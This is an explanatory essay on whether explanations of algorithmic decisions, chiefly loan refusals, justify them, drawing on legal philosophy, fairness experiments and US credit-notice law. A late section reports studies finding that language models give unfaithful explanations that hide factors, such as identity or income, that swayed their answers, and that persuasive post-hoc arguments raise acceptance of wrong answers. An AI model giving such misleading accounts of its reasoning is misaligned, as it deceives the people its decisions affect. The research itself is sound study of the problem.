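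Even if the rule is sound and the facts are correct, the lender cannot show that Ana would have defaulted, because a sound rule turns down many people who would have repaid. The lender can say only that it applied a defensible rule to true facts, so most of its justification for the individual decision comes from its justification for the system. Ana may reasonably feel that this has little to do with her, but the lender can offer nothing better unless she can point to a relevant difference between herself and other people with the same recorded facts.

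In the second case, Ana has lived at her address for four years, but the lender's file shows one. Her true score is 70. Even a good defence of the scorecard is irrelevant here. Whether she discovers the mistake depends on which explanation she gets. If the lender writes that she has been at her address for only one year, she will spot the error. If it writes that lower debt would have led to approval, which is true, she may never find out. Huang and Grote describe a similar case in which a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, Aisha. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio with a threshold she already met. They conclude that the bank should show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

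The third case is the hardest, because the lender has made no mistake in the ordinary sense. Huang and Grote give a medical example. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would have predicted otherwise if he were not a vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is sensible. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose sufferers tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of people, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%. Ana could argue similarly. If moving predicts default because many people move when they are short of money, it may predict nothing about someone whose employer transferred her. Both arguments depend on knowing why the pattern holds, and Yaojun also needs to know a good deal of medicine.

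Lawyers have long disagreed about what to do when a rule gives a bad result in a particular case. Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* discusses an imaginary businessman who dozes off while waiting for his train, breaking a rule against sleeping in the station. On one view, a judge may set aside the words of a rule when following them would defeat its purpose. The rule is then a presumption, which holds until someone gives a strong enough reason against it. On the opposing view, letting officials decide which results are absurd gives them too much power, and it may be better to accept an occasional absurd result.

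A lender faces the same choice. It could let loan officers waive the address criterion for people who can prove that their employers moved them. If it decides not to, it owes Ana its reason, such as that officers used to make exceptions mainly for people they liked. Repeating that she has lived at her address for only one year would not answer her.

In the fourth case, the address criterion was a manager's guess, but recent movers repay as well as anyone else. Reason codes and counterfactuals would be the same as before, since they describe the rule accurately. The lender can't correct the decision by giving Ana the 15 points she lost. If it drops the criterion, she has 50 points out of a possible 70, and the old pass mark of 70 would require full marks on everything else. The lender has to choose a new pass mark before anyone can tell whether she should get the loan, and it has to do this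 for everyone the criterion marked down.

### What a reason commits the lender to

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. Someone who gives a reason therefore commits herself, at least provisionally, to deciding the same way in other cases the reason covers. Suppose the lender tells Ana that she lost points because she moved last year. If Omar also moved last year and lost no points, Ana can ask what difference between them explains this. Because the lender gave moving as its reason, it needs an answer, though it may have one.

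The broader the reason a lender gives, the more it commits itself to. If the lender tells Ana that it marks people down for anything that predicts default, it commits itself to marking people down for being ill if illness predicts default, and it may not want to defend that. Making an exception also commits the lender. If it waives the address criterion because Ana's employer transferred her, the next applicant with a transfer letter can ask for the same treatment.

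By contrast, a counterfactual explanation commits the lender to very little. Given the other facts about her, Ana would have passed with debt below 35% of her income, but someone with equally low debt and a missed payment would fail. A lender could send each applicant a different true counterfactual without stating a general reason that anyone could hold it to. It could do the same with LIME's explanations, which may be valid for only one applicant.

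Commitments like these help people find faults that they could not find in any single letter. Suppose the lender tells one applicant that it requires three years at an address, and tells a similar applicant that it requires only one. Either standard might be reasonable, but the lender cannot defend using both. Someone has to collect and compare the letters to notice the inconsistency.

Deciding when two cases are alike is harder. People often appeal to Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, considers the maxim almost useless without a standard of likeness. Ana and Omar differ in thousands of ways, and the lender's reason for the address criterion has to determine which differences matter.

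Consistency also matters less when the earlier decision was bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an earlier decision can be evidence of how to decide a later case with the same facts if there are good reasons to think the earlier one was correct. If the address criterion is unsound, having marked Omar down is no reason to mark Ana down too, and treating them alike would mean correcting both scores.

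### Being treated as an individual

Ana might complain that the decision was based only on people who resemble her on the scorecard's three criteria, and not on her. Many people feel that institutions should treat them as individuals, and the complaint seems especially strong when a generally sound rule fits someone badly.

Schauer is also one of the main critics of this claim. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argues that nobody can make decisions about people without generalising. A loan officer who interviews Ana and trusts her because she is calm and well prepared relies on a generalisation about calm, well-prepared people, which may be less reliable than the scorecard. If Schauer is right, Ana can't object to the lender generalising about her unless it did so badly.

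Despite this criticism, Ana could make the more modest claim that the lender should consider relevant information it can reasonably obtain, including why she moved. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 recent movers, of whom 20% defaulted. Fifty of the 1,000 moved because of a job transfer, and only four of those fifty (8%) defaulted. This suggests that the lender should treat transferred employees differently from other recent movers.

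But with only 50 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. If the lender also looked at Ana's profession and region, it might find only two or three similar people in its records. With enough facts, the group would contain only Ana, and the lender would have nobody to learn from. Collecting more facts also costs money and intrudes on applicants' privacy, and the extra facts will count against some applicants. So the lender has to decide how many facts to consider, and it can defend that decision only as a policy for all applicants. It should at least let applicants report unusual circumstances, since they often know what sets them apart and the lender does not.

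### Facts within a person's control

Leben thinks explanations matter to people like Ana because they are evidence of whether a past decision was fair. Following a liberal egalitarian tradition in political philosophy, he holds that an institution may treat one person worse than another only because of features that were plausibly under each person's control. He mentions surveys in which most Americans favour charging smokers more for health insurance, while only a minority favour charging overweight people more. Both traits predict medical costs, but people tend to see smoking as more of a choice.

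Leben concludes that a good explanation uses counterfactuals to show both that a change within the applicant's control would have led to approval and that changing an irrelevant trait, such as her sex or race, would not have. He thinks a ranking of factors is unnecessary, because it describes how the model used the actual facts, not which other facts would have produced a better result.

Leben also denies that lenders owe people advice about how to succeed next time. A refusal can block someone's access to basic goods such as housing, so the lender must justify it, but he thinks the lender then has no further duty to help the applicant. Similarly, job applicants would like to know what their future colleagues earn, but this does not give them a right to find out. A record of late payments shows how justifying a refusal differs from giving advice. On Leben's view, the record is a fair reason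 to refuse an applicant because she could have paid on time, even though she cannot now change it.

Control is a matter of degree. Leben ranks three changes that might have led to a loan: paying off 2,000 dollars of debt, paying off 5,000 dollars, and paying off 5,000 dollars and changing careers. All three may be possible, but each requires the person to sacrifice more of their other goals than the one before, so each is weaker evidence that the refusal was fair.

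Suppose again that Ana moved because her employer transferred her. To stay, she would have had to give up her job, which is about as demanding as Leben's last example. By his principle, then, her address is a poor reason to treat her worse than others.

Yet the lender could pass his test for a good explanation. It can truthfully tell Ana that she would have got the loan if she had paid off a little more than 1,500 dollars, which may well have been within her control. Lena has the same debt and the same clean record but has lived at one address for three years, so she scores 70 and gets the loan. Ana could hardly have avoided the only difference between them. She could have qualified another way, but that does not make it fair to take points off for that difference.

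Leben could require that the applicant had control over every fact that affected the decision. But people also get into debt because of illness or redundancy, so a strict version of this requirement would leave lenders with very few facts to use.

He mentions a rival view on which a fact may count if it is relevant to the purpose of the decision. Ana's address may then count if it helps the lender predict repayment, whether or not she chose to move. Relevance might also exclude some facts that people do control, such as how long they charge their phones at night. But if any fact that predicts repayment is relevant, phone charging could be relevant too. Defenders of this view must therefore also explain why some predictive facts are relevant and others are not, and Ana would still need to be told why her address is relevant.

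### Whether the justification must match the decision

Babic and colleagues think a good reason for refusing Ana a loan could justify the refusal even if it played no part in the lender's decision. They compare this to appeals in American federal courts, where a judge generally reviews the reasons the trial judge gave and does not ask what really moved her. The appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police, but he considers only whether her stated reasons are sound. Babic and colleagues admit that evidence of a bribe would be different.

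Babic and colleagues apply the same idea to Tom, who is low in a queue for a kidney transplant. A technical account of the algorithm would not show him whether his place is justified. He would need to hear how the hospital weighed his need, his chance of a successful operation and his likely survival against those of other patients, and which facts, such as race, it refuses to consider. Suppose the White patients are all in their fifties and in poor health, the Black patients, including Tom, are all in their twenties and in good health, and every White patient is ranked above every Black patient. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place, though they consider whether it would matter if a fair lottery had produced the order.

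Babic and colleagues are sceptical about automating such justifications, but some philosophers who share their general view would allow it. These philosophers imagine one system that makes a recommendation and a second that writes an argument for it, drawing on the relevant science and moral philosophy. The argument would not have to describe how the first system reached its recommendation.

Critics say these arguments add nothing to a good track record. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and provides a written justification. If they disagree, it seems people should follow A. Defenders reply that B's argument might point out a fact showing A has made one of its rare mistakes.

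A convincing argument could justify trusting a less accurate system over a more accurate one, but it would have to be extremely good. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and system B 80%, both answer yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. A is right and B is wrong in 0.99 × 0.2 = 19.8% of cases, and B is right and A is wrong in 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8%. So when they disagree, A is right about 25 times as often as B. B's convincing arguments would justify following it only if they were more than about 25 times as likely to appear when it is right as when it is wrong. If B could produce a convincing defence of even half its mistakes, such arguments would be at most twice as likely to appear when it is right.

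Critics also describe such arguments as rationalisations, since the second system writes one whether or not the recommendation is correct. Defenders admit that people may fall for a bad argument, but point out that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a mistake somewhere, and that people are better at finding mistakes in others' reasoning than in their own. A doctor might notice that an argument for a treatment cites a trial that never took place. Such mistakes are harder to find in lending. Ana does have considerable debt and did move recently, and a sensible lender might refuse her for those reasons. If she would have repaid, checking the argument would not reveal it.

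The proposal also assumes that a person considers the argument before making the final decision. The written reasons could then become that person's own. In practice, officials may have little time to consider the argument. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law blog, warns that AI could be the perfect source of recommendations for overworked decision makers to rubber-stamp. One system would find the result that best fits similar past cases, and another would supply the reasons.

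Courts, too, sometimes reach a result before working out their reasons. The legal scholar Sherwin, replying to Schauer's views on judge-made law, notes that Schauer cites Oliver Wendell Holmes's praise of common-law judges for deciding a case before they work out the principle behind it. But a principle that a court announces can bind it in later cases, and people who give reasons tend to adjust their later conduct to match them. When one program makes the decisions and a separate program explains them, the explanations don't affect later decisions, so they may not indicate how the next applicant will be treated.

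Zerilli takes a middle position by requiring that an explanation let people track the system's behaviour. Under this requirement, the lender cannot justify refusing Ana by citing the loss of her job, because the scorecard does not record it. If she found a new job and applied again, she would still score 55. She could not use the explanation to plan, and the lender would not be committing itself to act on it.

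Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also reject generated justifications that merely rationalise a system's outputs. They want institutions to explain the norms and values behind a system. They distinguish local justifications, which help someone judge her own result, from global ones, which concern the whole system. They think people need both to decide whether and how to challenge a decision.

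Kolářová and Schmude want justifications to present several points of view and invite disagreement. Their two sample justifications concern a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One gives arguments for and against the claim that wrong ratings could harm people, and the other lists the ethical principles the agency adopted. These samples could help a jobseeker decide what she thinks of the system, but both address general questions, so she would not learn from them whether her own low rating was right.

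### Contesting a decision

Ana may be less interested in understanding the refusal than in reversing it. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that someone can use as grounds for demanding that an institution revoke its decision. The information only has to show a serious possibility that the decision was wrong, so that the institution ought to review the case.

They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result in future. Someone who asks for advice usually assumes the decision was acceptable, and the lender has no particular reason to mislead her. But someone who contests a decision is looking for a mistake that the lender may prefer to hide.

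Counterfactuals are better suited to recourse. Many can be true of the same decision, and which ones are useful depends on the purpose. Suppose Kenji would have got a job if he had had another year of experience, and also if he had been white. The first fact helps him plan, but only the second gives him grounds for a complaint, and an employer that can choose what to tell him will probably mention the first. Checking race and sex separately would not be enough, because a model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. With n such traits there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, which is 7 for three traits and 1,023 for ten.

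Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows which questions are worth asking. A caseworker might have told Yaojun to ask about his diet and his blood disorder. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with unlimited questions might be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote accept that this is expensive and leave open how much expense is tolerable.

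Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that people who want to contest a decision need evidence more than explanations. He collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and recorded whether the challengers obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs, outputs or treatment of similar people. He counted a case as a success if it led to a judgment, an injunction, an official finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had at least some evidence (93%), but in only one of the 11 in which they had none (9%).

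The quality of the explanation made almost no difference to whether a challenge succeeded. Among challengers with evidence, 94% succeeded when the organisation had given a detailed explanation, 92% when it had given a partial one and 94% when it had given none. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

Stewart stresses that these figures do not show that evidence causes people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases may find it easier both to obtain evidence and to win. He also coded all the cases himself, very few of the resolved cases lacked evidence, and his tables disagree slightly about how many cases were lost. His coding may also exaggerate the pattern. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access to evidence if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can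 do that are already closer to winning.

In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access to evidence about the algorithms but still lost, because US law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. To succeed, a challenger needs a rule against what the system did, as well as proof that the system did it.

Stewart proposes that anyone who receives an adverse decision should be able to test the system with altered facts, up to about 50 times. In his hypothetical example, an automated hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to explain why this difference is legitimate.

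A test like this would be useful when the rule is secret or too hard to understand, but Ana would learn nothing new from it, since she has the scorecard and can do the sums herself. To correct a wrong address, she needs to see her file, and to ask for an exception, she needs someone at the lender with the authority to grant one. If she suspects that the address criterion is unsound, she needs the lender's records of past borrowers and someone who can analyse them. Few applicants could arrange that over a single loan, though one analysis would serve everyone who has lost points for moving.

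## Experiments on explanations and judgements of fairness

Most people who are refused a loan never see the lender's records, so they have to judge the lender's rule from the explanation they receive. Of the many experiments on how people respond to such explanations, most test whether an explanation makes a decision seem fairer, but an explanation can do that without helping anyone recognise an unfair rule.

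### Three measures

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision or process is, usually on a numbered scale. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026), a conference paper, treats it as a subjective perception of what is appropriate. Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or by counting how often people follow the system's advice. Detection is people's ability to tell an unfair rule from a fair one. Researchers can measure it only if they already know which rule is unfair, so they often create an unfair rule themselves.

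Suppose researchers show people two versions of Ana's scorecard, one of which secretly takes ten points from women. Without an explanation, people rate both versions 3 out of 7 for fairness. With an explanation, they rate both 5. The explanation has raised perceived fairness, and probably trust, but it hasn't helped people tell the two versions apart. If it had, they would have rated the biased version lower. Researchers who test only one version can't measure that difference, although they can still ask people whether they noticed anything wrong.

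### Whether explanations make decisions seem fairer

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) tested four styles of explanation using short stories in which a computer made a decision against someone, such as refusing a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. Each explanation either listed how much each fact had counted, gave counterfactuals, described a similar person from past records, or gave statistics for people of the same age, sex or income. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, whether they understood the process, whether the factors were appropriate, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

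In an online experiment with 325 people, each participant saw 12 stories, all with the same style of explanation or all with none. The style made little difference, significantly affecting only ratings of the appropriateness of the factors and, in the loan stories, the fairness of the process. In a second experiment, 65 people read about applicants whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each giving a different style of explanation. Now that people could compare the styles, they rated them differently, and the similar-person style generally did worst. One insurer, for example, denied Sarah its cheapest rate because Claire, a driver much like her, had later had an accident.

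Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people, whose comments suggest how people use an explanation to judge whether a decision is fair. One approved of a decision because the computer had reasoned much as the participant had. Another accepted that young men should pay more for insurance because they have more accidents, while a third objected that nobody chooses their gender. Binns and colleagues suggest that the style of explanation may have mattered so little because people had strong views about particular facts. The explanations were invented, so there was no real decision rule that participants could understand correctly or incorrectly.

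Later experiments that compared giving an explanation with giving none found clearer effects. In the Delft University of Technology study *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues told 267 people about Kim, whom a bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Some participants read an explanation that gave some counterfactuals and the weight of each fact. The researchers also varied whether an employee checked decisions the system was unsure about, and whether Kim could contest the refusal.

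Participants rated the information Kim received and, separately, the fairness of the bank's procedure. Explanations strongly improved ratings of the information, accounting for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The chance to contest the decision strongly improved ratings of the procedure, accounting for about 14% of such variation. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human checks improved ratings of the procedure. Ratings of the procedure predicted judgements of overall fairness much more strongly than ratings of the information did, with coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27, so explanations mainly improved the part of the process that mattered less to people's overall judgement.

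People tended to think that Kim had little voice in the process even when they read that Kim could contest the decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating was −0.81 or −0.65, depending on the form of appeal, compared with −1.84 among people who read that Kim could not contest it.

Kim's explanation described how the system had reached its decision, whereas Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, tested something closer to a justification. They asked 921 Austrians to imagine that a company had rejected them for a senior marketing job after an interview with either an AI system or a human recruiter. Half of them received a letter explaining that the leading candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience as well as a background in senior management. The average ratings, out of 5, were:

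| Who decided | Fair outcome, no reason | Fair outcome, with reason | Fair process, no reason | Fair process, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.86 | 2.18 | 1.70 | 2.10 |
| Human | 2.18 | 2.23 | 2.12 | 2.32 |

The reason made the AI's decision seem about as fair as an unexplained human one. The small rise in outcome fairness for the human recruiter was not statistically significant. Every average was below the middle of the scale, perhaps partly because the story described an unpleasant process with overly personal questions. The letter gave a reason for choosing other candidates but did not defend those questions, yet people who received it also rated the process as fairer. A good reason for the result seems to have improved their opinion of the process as well.

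### More information and more trust

Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, ran a pilot with 58 people, using loan refusals from a model they had trained on a public dataset of home loan decisions. One group saw only the facts about the applicant, a second also saw the facts ranked by importance, and a third saw the ranking and three counterfactuals. The third group gave higher average ratings than the first, both for the fairness of the process (3.91 against 3.28 out of 5) and for trustworthiness (3.83 against 2.92).

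All three groups judged the same model, which used the applicant's gender, the factor most participants considered least appropriate. More information still led to better ratings. This may have been partly reasonable, since the ranking showed that gender counted least. But people who rated the process as fair did not necessarily understand it better. Perceived fairness of the process had a correlation of 0.78 with trust but only 0.23 (not statistically significant) with how understandable people found the explanation.

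Other studies found a closer link between understanding and fairness. The two had a correlation of 0.40 in the experiment by Binns and colleagues. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), which used a loan approval game, found that people often equated "understandable" decisions with fair ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues advised great caution because their pilot was so small, and the effect on procedural fairness weakened when they controlled for participants' gender. But Schöffer's doctoral thesis, *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (2023), reports a later study with the same general result. People thought better of a system when they had more information about it, and Schöffer warns that a dishonest designer could use this to win trust for a bad system.

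### Whether people recognise an unfair rule

People readily object to openly stated discriminatory reasons. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, told 209 people about Taylor, a software developer whom an AI system rejected for a job. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason, or explained that it rejected Taylor because she lacked experience or because she was a woman. Participants judged the decision less fair when the reason was her gender than when it was her lack of experience or when the system gave no reason. The version they read accounted for about a third of the variation in their fairness ratings.

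The participants also thought the system explained its decision better when it gave either reason than when it gave none. They evidently understood that a system can explain a decision clearly without justifying it. The discriminatory reason made them blame the developer and the company more, but it didn't make them blame the AI system more.

This experiment tested whether people object to an unfair reason that they did not have to discover themselves. Real employers seldom admit to discriminating, and they can give plausible reasons for individual decisions that result from a discriminatory rule.

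Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, measured indirectly whether people detected bias by comparing their ratings of a biased model and a corrected one. They asked 160 online workers in the United States to judge a system that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Half saw a model trained on the original records, which treated African American defendants as a higher risk. The other half saw a model trained on data adjusted to reduce this bias. The adjustment changed the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036.

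Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7, with explanations in one of the four styles from the 2018 study. This time the explanations came from real models. The list of weights and the group statistics described the model as a whole, while the counterfactuals and the similar cases concerned an individual defendant.

The experiment covered two kinds of unfairness. The original model was biased as a whole, and it would have made the opposite prediction for particular defendants if their race alone had been different. Two of each participant's six cases involved such defendants.

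On average, participants rated the biased model as less fair than the corrected one, and the race-dependent cases as less fair than the others. Explanations of single cases exposed the race-dependent cases better than explanations of the whole model did. The most effective explanation stated that the system would have made a different prediction if the defendant had been white. Dodge and colleagues found no style that was clearly best at exposing the whole model's bias.

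However, about a third of participants thought it was fair to consider race when predicting crime, or were neutral about it. They did not rate the biased model as less fair than the corrected one. An explanation can reveal that race changed a prediction, but people will judge the model unfair for that reason only if they also think race should not affect predictions.

Participants may have given the low ratings because the evidence was weak, rather than because of the role of race. The race-dependent cases were all close calls, in which the original model's average confidence was only 52%, and the similar-case explanations showed what percentage of matching people had the predicted result. A low fairness rating therefore does not show that someone has identified the actual problem with a decision.

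In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) measured perceived fairness, trust and detection in one experiment. They made a rule that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam (the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States) and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the rule is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

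The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates and the rule's predictions for them. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, and a third saw profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores as well. The information was all correct but did not reveal the rule.

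People with the most information agreed with the rule 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They averaged 25.3 on the trust questionnaire, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. Ratings for racial fairness averaged 3.9 out of 7 in the group with the least information and 4.8 in each of the other two. Ratings for gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

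People got worse at detecting the problem as they were given more information. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender when they described the model in their own words, and smaller shares of the other groups did. Nobody in any group worked out the rule.

The groups were small, and Correll and colleagues chose the extra information to mislead. For example, they showed how similar candidates had done in the exam instead of what the model predicted for them, which hid that the model failed every Black man. The experiment shows that true information can hide a bad rule, but not that every explanation does so. Stating the rule in one sentence would probably have exposed it at once, given how people reacted to the open discrimination in Taylor's case.

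Designers could also tell people about a system's bias directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 people without expertise to decide whether to grant prisoners parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to imaginary prisoners of different races and sexes, to separate participants' own biases from patterns in the records.

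Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone, but their decisions were only marginally fairer than with recommendations but no charts. The researchers had balanced the recommendations to favour no group, which may explain much of the improvement. They had also generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment did not test whether people could detect a system's real bias. They measured how fair people's own decisions were, which differs from all three measures above.

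A warning about bias may also change people's decisions without making them fairer. In an experiment described in Schöffer's thesis, people relied on AI advice differently depending on whether the explanation revealed that the system used sensitive information such as gender. These changes in reliance had opposing effects on the fairness of the decisions.

### Explanations written by language models

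A language model can quickly write a fluent explanation for almost any decision, and several recent experiments have tested the effects of such explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to explain AI systems. Adding an explanation written by a language model raised their average rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

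An explanation can make people feel that they understand a system without improving their understanding much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

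Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared accounts of how a model reached an answer with arguments that the answer was right. They gave 125 people difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had chosen people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25:

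| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. That is slightly too strong, because people who read them made more correct judgements than people who saw only the answer. But they also accepted more wrong answers than any other group, while people who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest. The differences are fairly small for groups of this size, and the participants judged answers to physics questions, which does not involve judging fairness.

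In 83% of cases, people found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the model's written reasoning. But a different model, which had played no part in producing the answer, had written the argument afterwards. Selbst and Barocas worry that people mistake explanations for justifications, but here people seem to have mistaken a justification for an explanation.

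Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether such explanations improve decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they made people rely more on AI predictions without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People were right 72.5% of the time with explanations from a language model and 48.5% with only the AI's answer. They corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes with the explanations and 27.5% without them.

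Some of this disagreement may be due to the task. An LSAT question usually contains all the information needed to answer it, so people can check an argument against the text, whereas Ana could check a lender's explanation only against what she knows about herself.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, warns that people may not notice when a convincing explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what influenced the model. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found unfaithful explanations from two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers compared how much various facts affected the models' answers with how often the explanations mentioned them. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the explanations often discussed how people had behaved but left out their identity, even when it had influenced the answer. In one example, the models' answers depended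 on two people's relative incomes, but the explanations never gave income as a reason. Newer models may do this less often, but a reader cannot detect such an omission from a single explanation.

Explanations may treat people unequally even when the decisions are the same. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical hiring system that rejects two equally qualified candidates, one with a stereotypically white male name and the other with a stereotypically Black female name. The system encourages him to apply again once he has filled a gap in his qualifications, but tells her only that she does not appear to meet the requirements.

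## What the law requires a refused person to be told

A lender that can choose its own explanation may choose one that makes a bad rule look fair. Laws in the United States and the European Union restrict that choice by entitling refused people to certain information. These legal rights are narrower than the moral right to an explanation that some philosophers defend. Most require a lender to explain a refusal but not to show that the refusal was right.

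### The American notice of reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating on grounds of sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added other grounds, including race, religion and age. The Act requires a lender that turns someone down to give "specific reasons". Selbst and Barocas quote a 1976 Senate report which argued that lenders would be discouraged from discriminating only if they knew they had to explain themselves. A loan officer who wants to refuse an applicant because she is a woman must either admit it or invent another reason. The report also said these explanations would educate people, such as an applicant who learns that a lender refused her because she had not lived in the area for long.

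Regulation B contains the detailed rules. In the 2018 version that Selbst and Barocas quote, the lender must state its principal reasons and be specific about them. It may not simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach its pass mark or meet its internal standards. An official sample form offers 24 reasons to choose from, and most lenders keep to them because proper use of the form protects them legally. Two of the 24 fit Ana, so her letter might read:

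> We are unable to approve your application for a loan. The principal reasons for our decision are:
>
> Excessive obligations in relation to income
>
> Length of residence

The lender must tell Ana more than that her score was too low, even though that is why it refused her. But it can leave out her score of 55, the pass mark of 70, the 35% limit on debt and the three years at one address. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the lender need not describe "how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The notice therefore briefly explains one result. These rules give Ana no right to hear why the lender thinks recent movers are a bad risk, or why that would justify refusing her.

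The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 deals mainly with the information behind such decisions. It limits who may see a person's credit report, lets people see their own reports, and requires credit bureaus to have procedures for ensuring accuracy and resolving disputes. Congress later added a duty to send notices, which also covers employers who reject someone because of credit information. If the lender got a wrong address history for Ana from a credit bureau, her rights under this Act could help her more than the letter would, because she can't learn from the words "length of residence" how long the lender thinks she has lived at her address.

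### What the notice leaves out

The legal scholar Winnie Taylor studied these notices soon after Congress introduced them. She found that people could easily act on some reasons, such as "no credit file" or "unable to verify income", but that "length of employment" was harder to understand or act on. "Length of residence" has the same problem. Ana can guess that staying longer would help, but she can't tell whether she needs two more years or ten.

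Taylor also imagined a scorecard with eight factors and an applicant who misses the pass mark by one point. A slightly better result on any factor would have got him the loan, so all eight are principal reasons for the refusal. Yet according to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A lender that lists four leaves out four others that mattered just as much. Selbst and Barocas think the applicant would learn more from a short description of the scoring system that told him there were eight factors, how many points each was worth and that he was one point short.

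The notice also does less against discrimination than the Senate committee hoped in its report. A lender that takes points from women for being women has to lie in its letters, and the risk of getting caught may deter it. But a lender that deliberately uses a proxy for race can honestly give the proxy as its reason without saying why it chose that proxy. A third lender might not want to discriminate but still use a rule that refuses far more Black applicants than white ones. Each applicant would receive an accurate letter about his own file, and none of them could see the pattern. Selbst and Barocas conclude that such a letter gives an applicant no basis for suing over the effects of the rule. He would need to know how the lender treats other people and why it designed the rule that way.

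The duty to give notice may still affect which rules lenders adopt. Selbst and Barocas observed in 2018 that lenders did not seem to use very complex models, and that their predictions tended to rely on facts with an obvious connection to default, such as past payments. They think the notice laws are the likely reason. A lender would probably rather drop a criterion about breakfast fruit than explain it in thousands of letters. This pressure favours rules that sound sensible to customers, which can still be unfair.

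### Federal guidance on complex models

A lender that does not understand its own model may struggle to give specific reasons. According to a summary on Mondaq, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises lenders, took the view in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that using a black-box model does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons.

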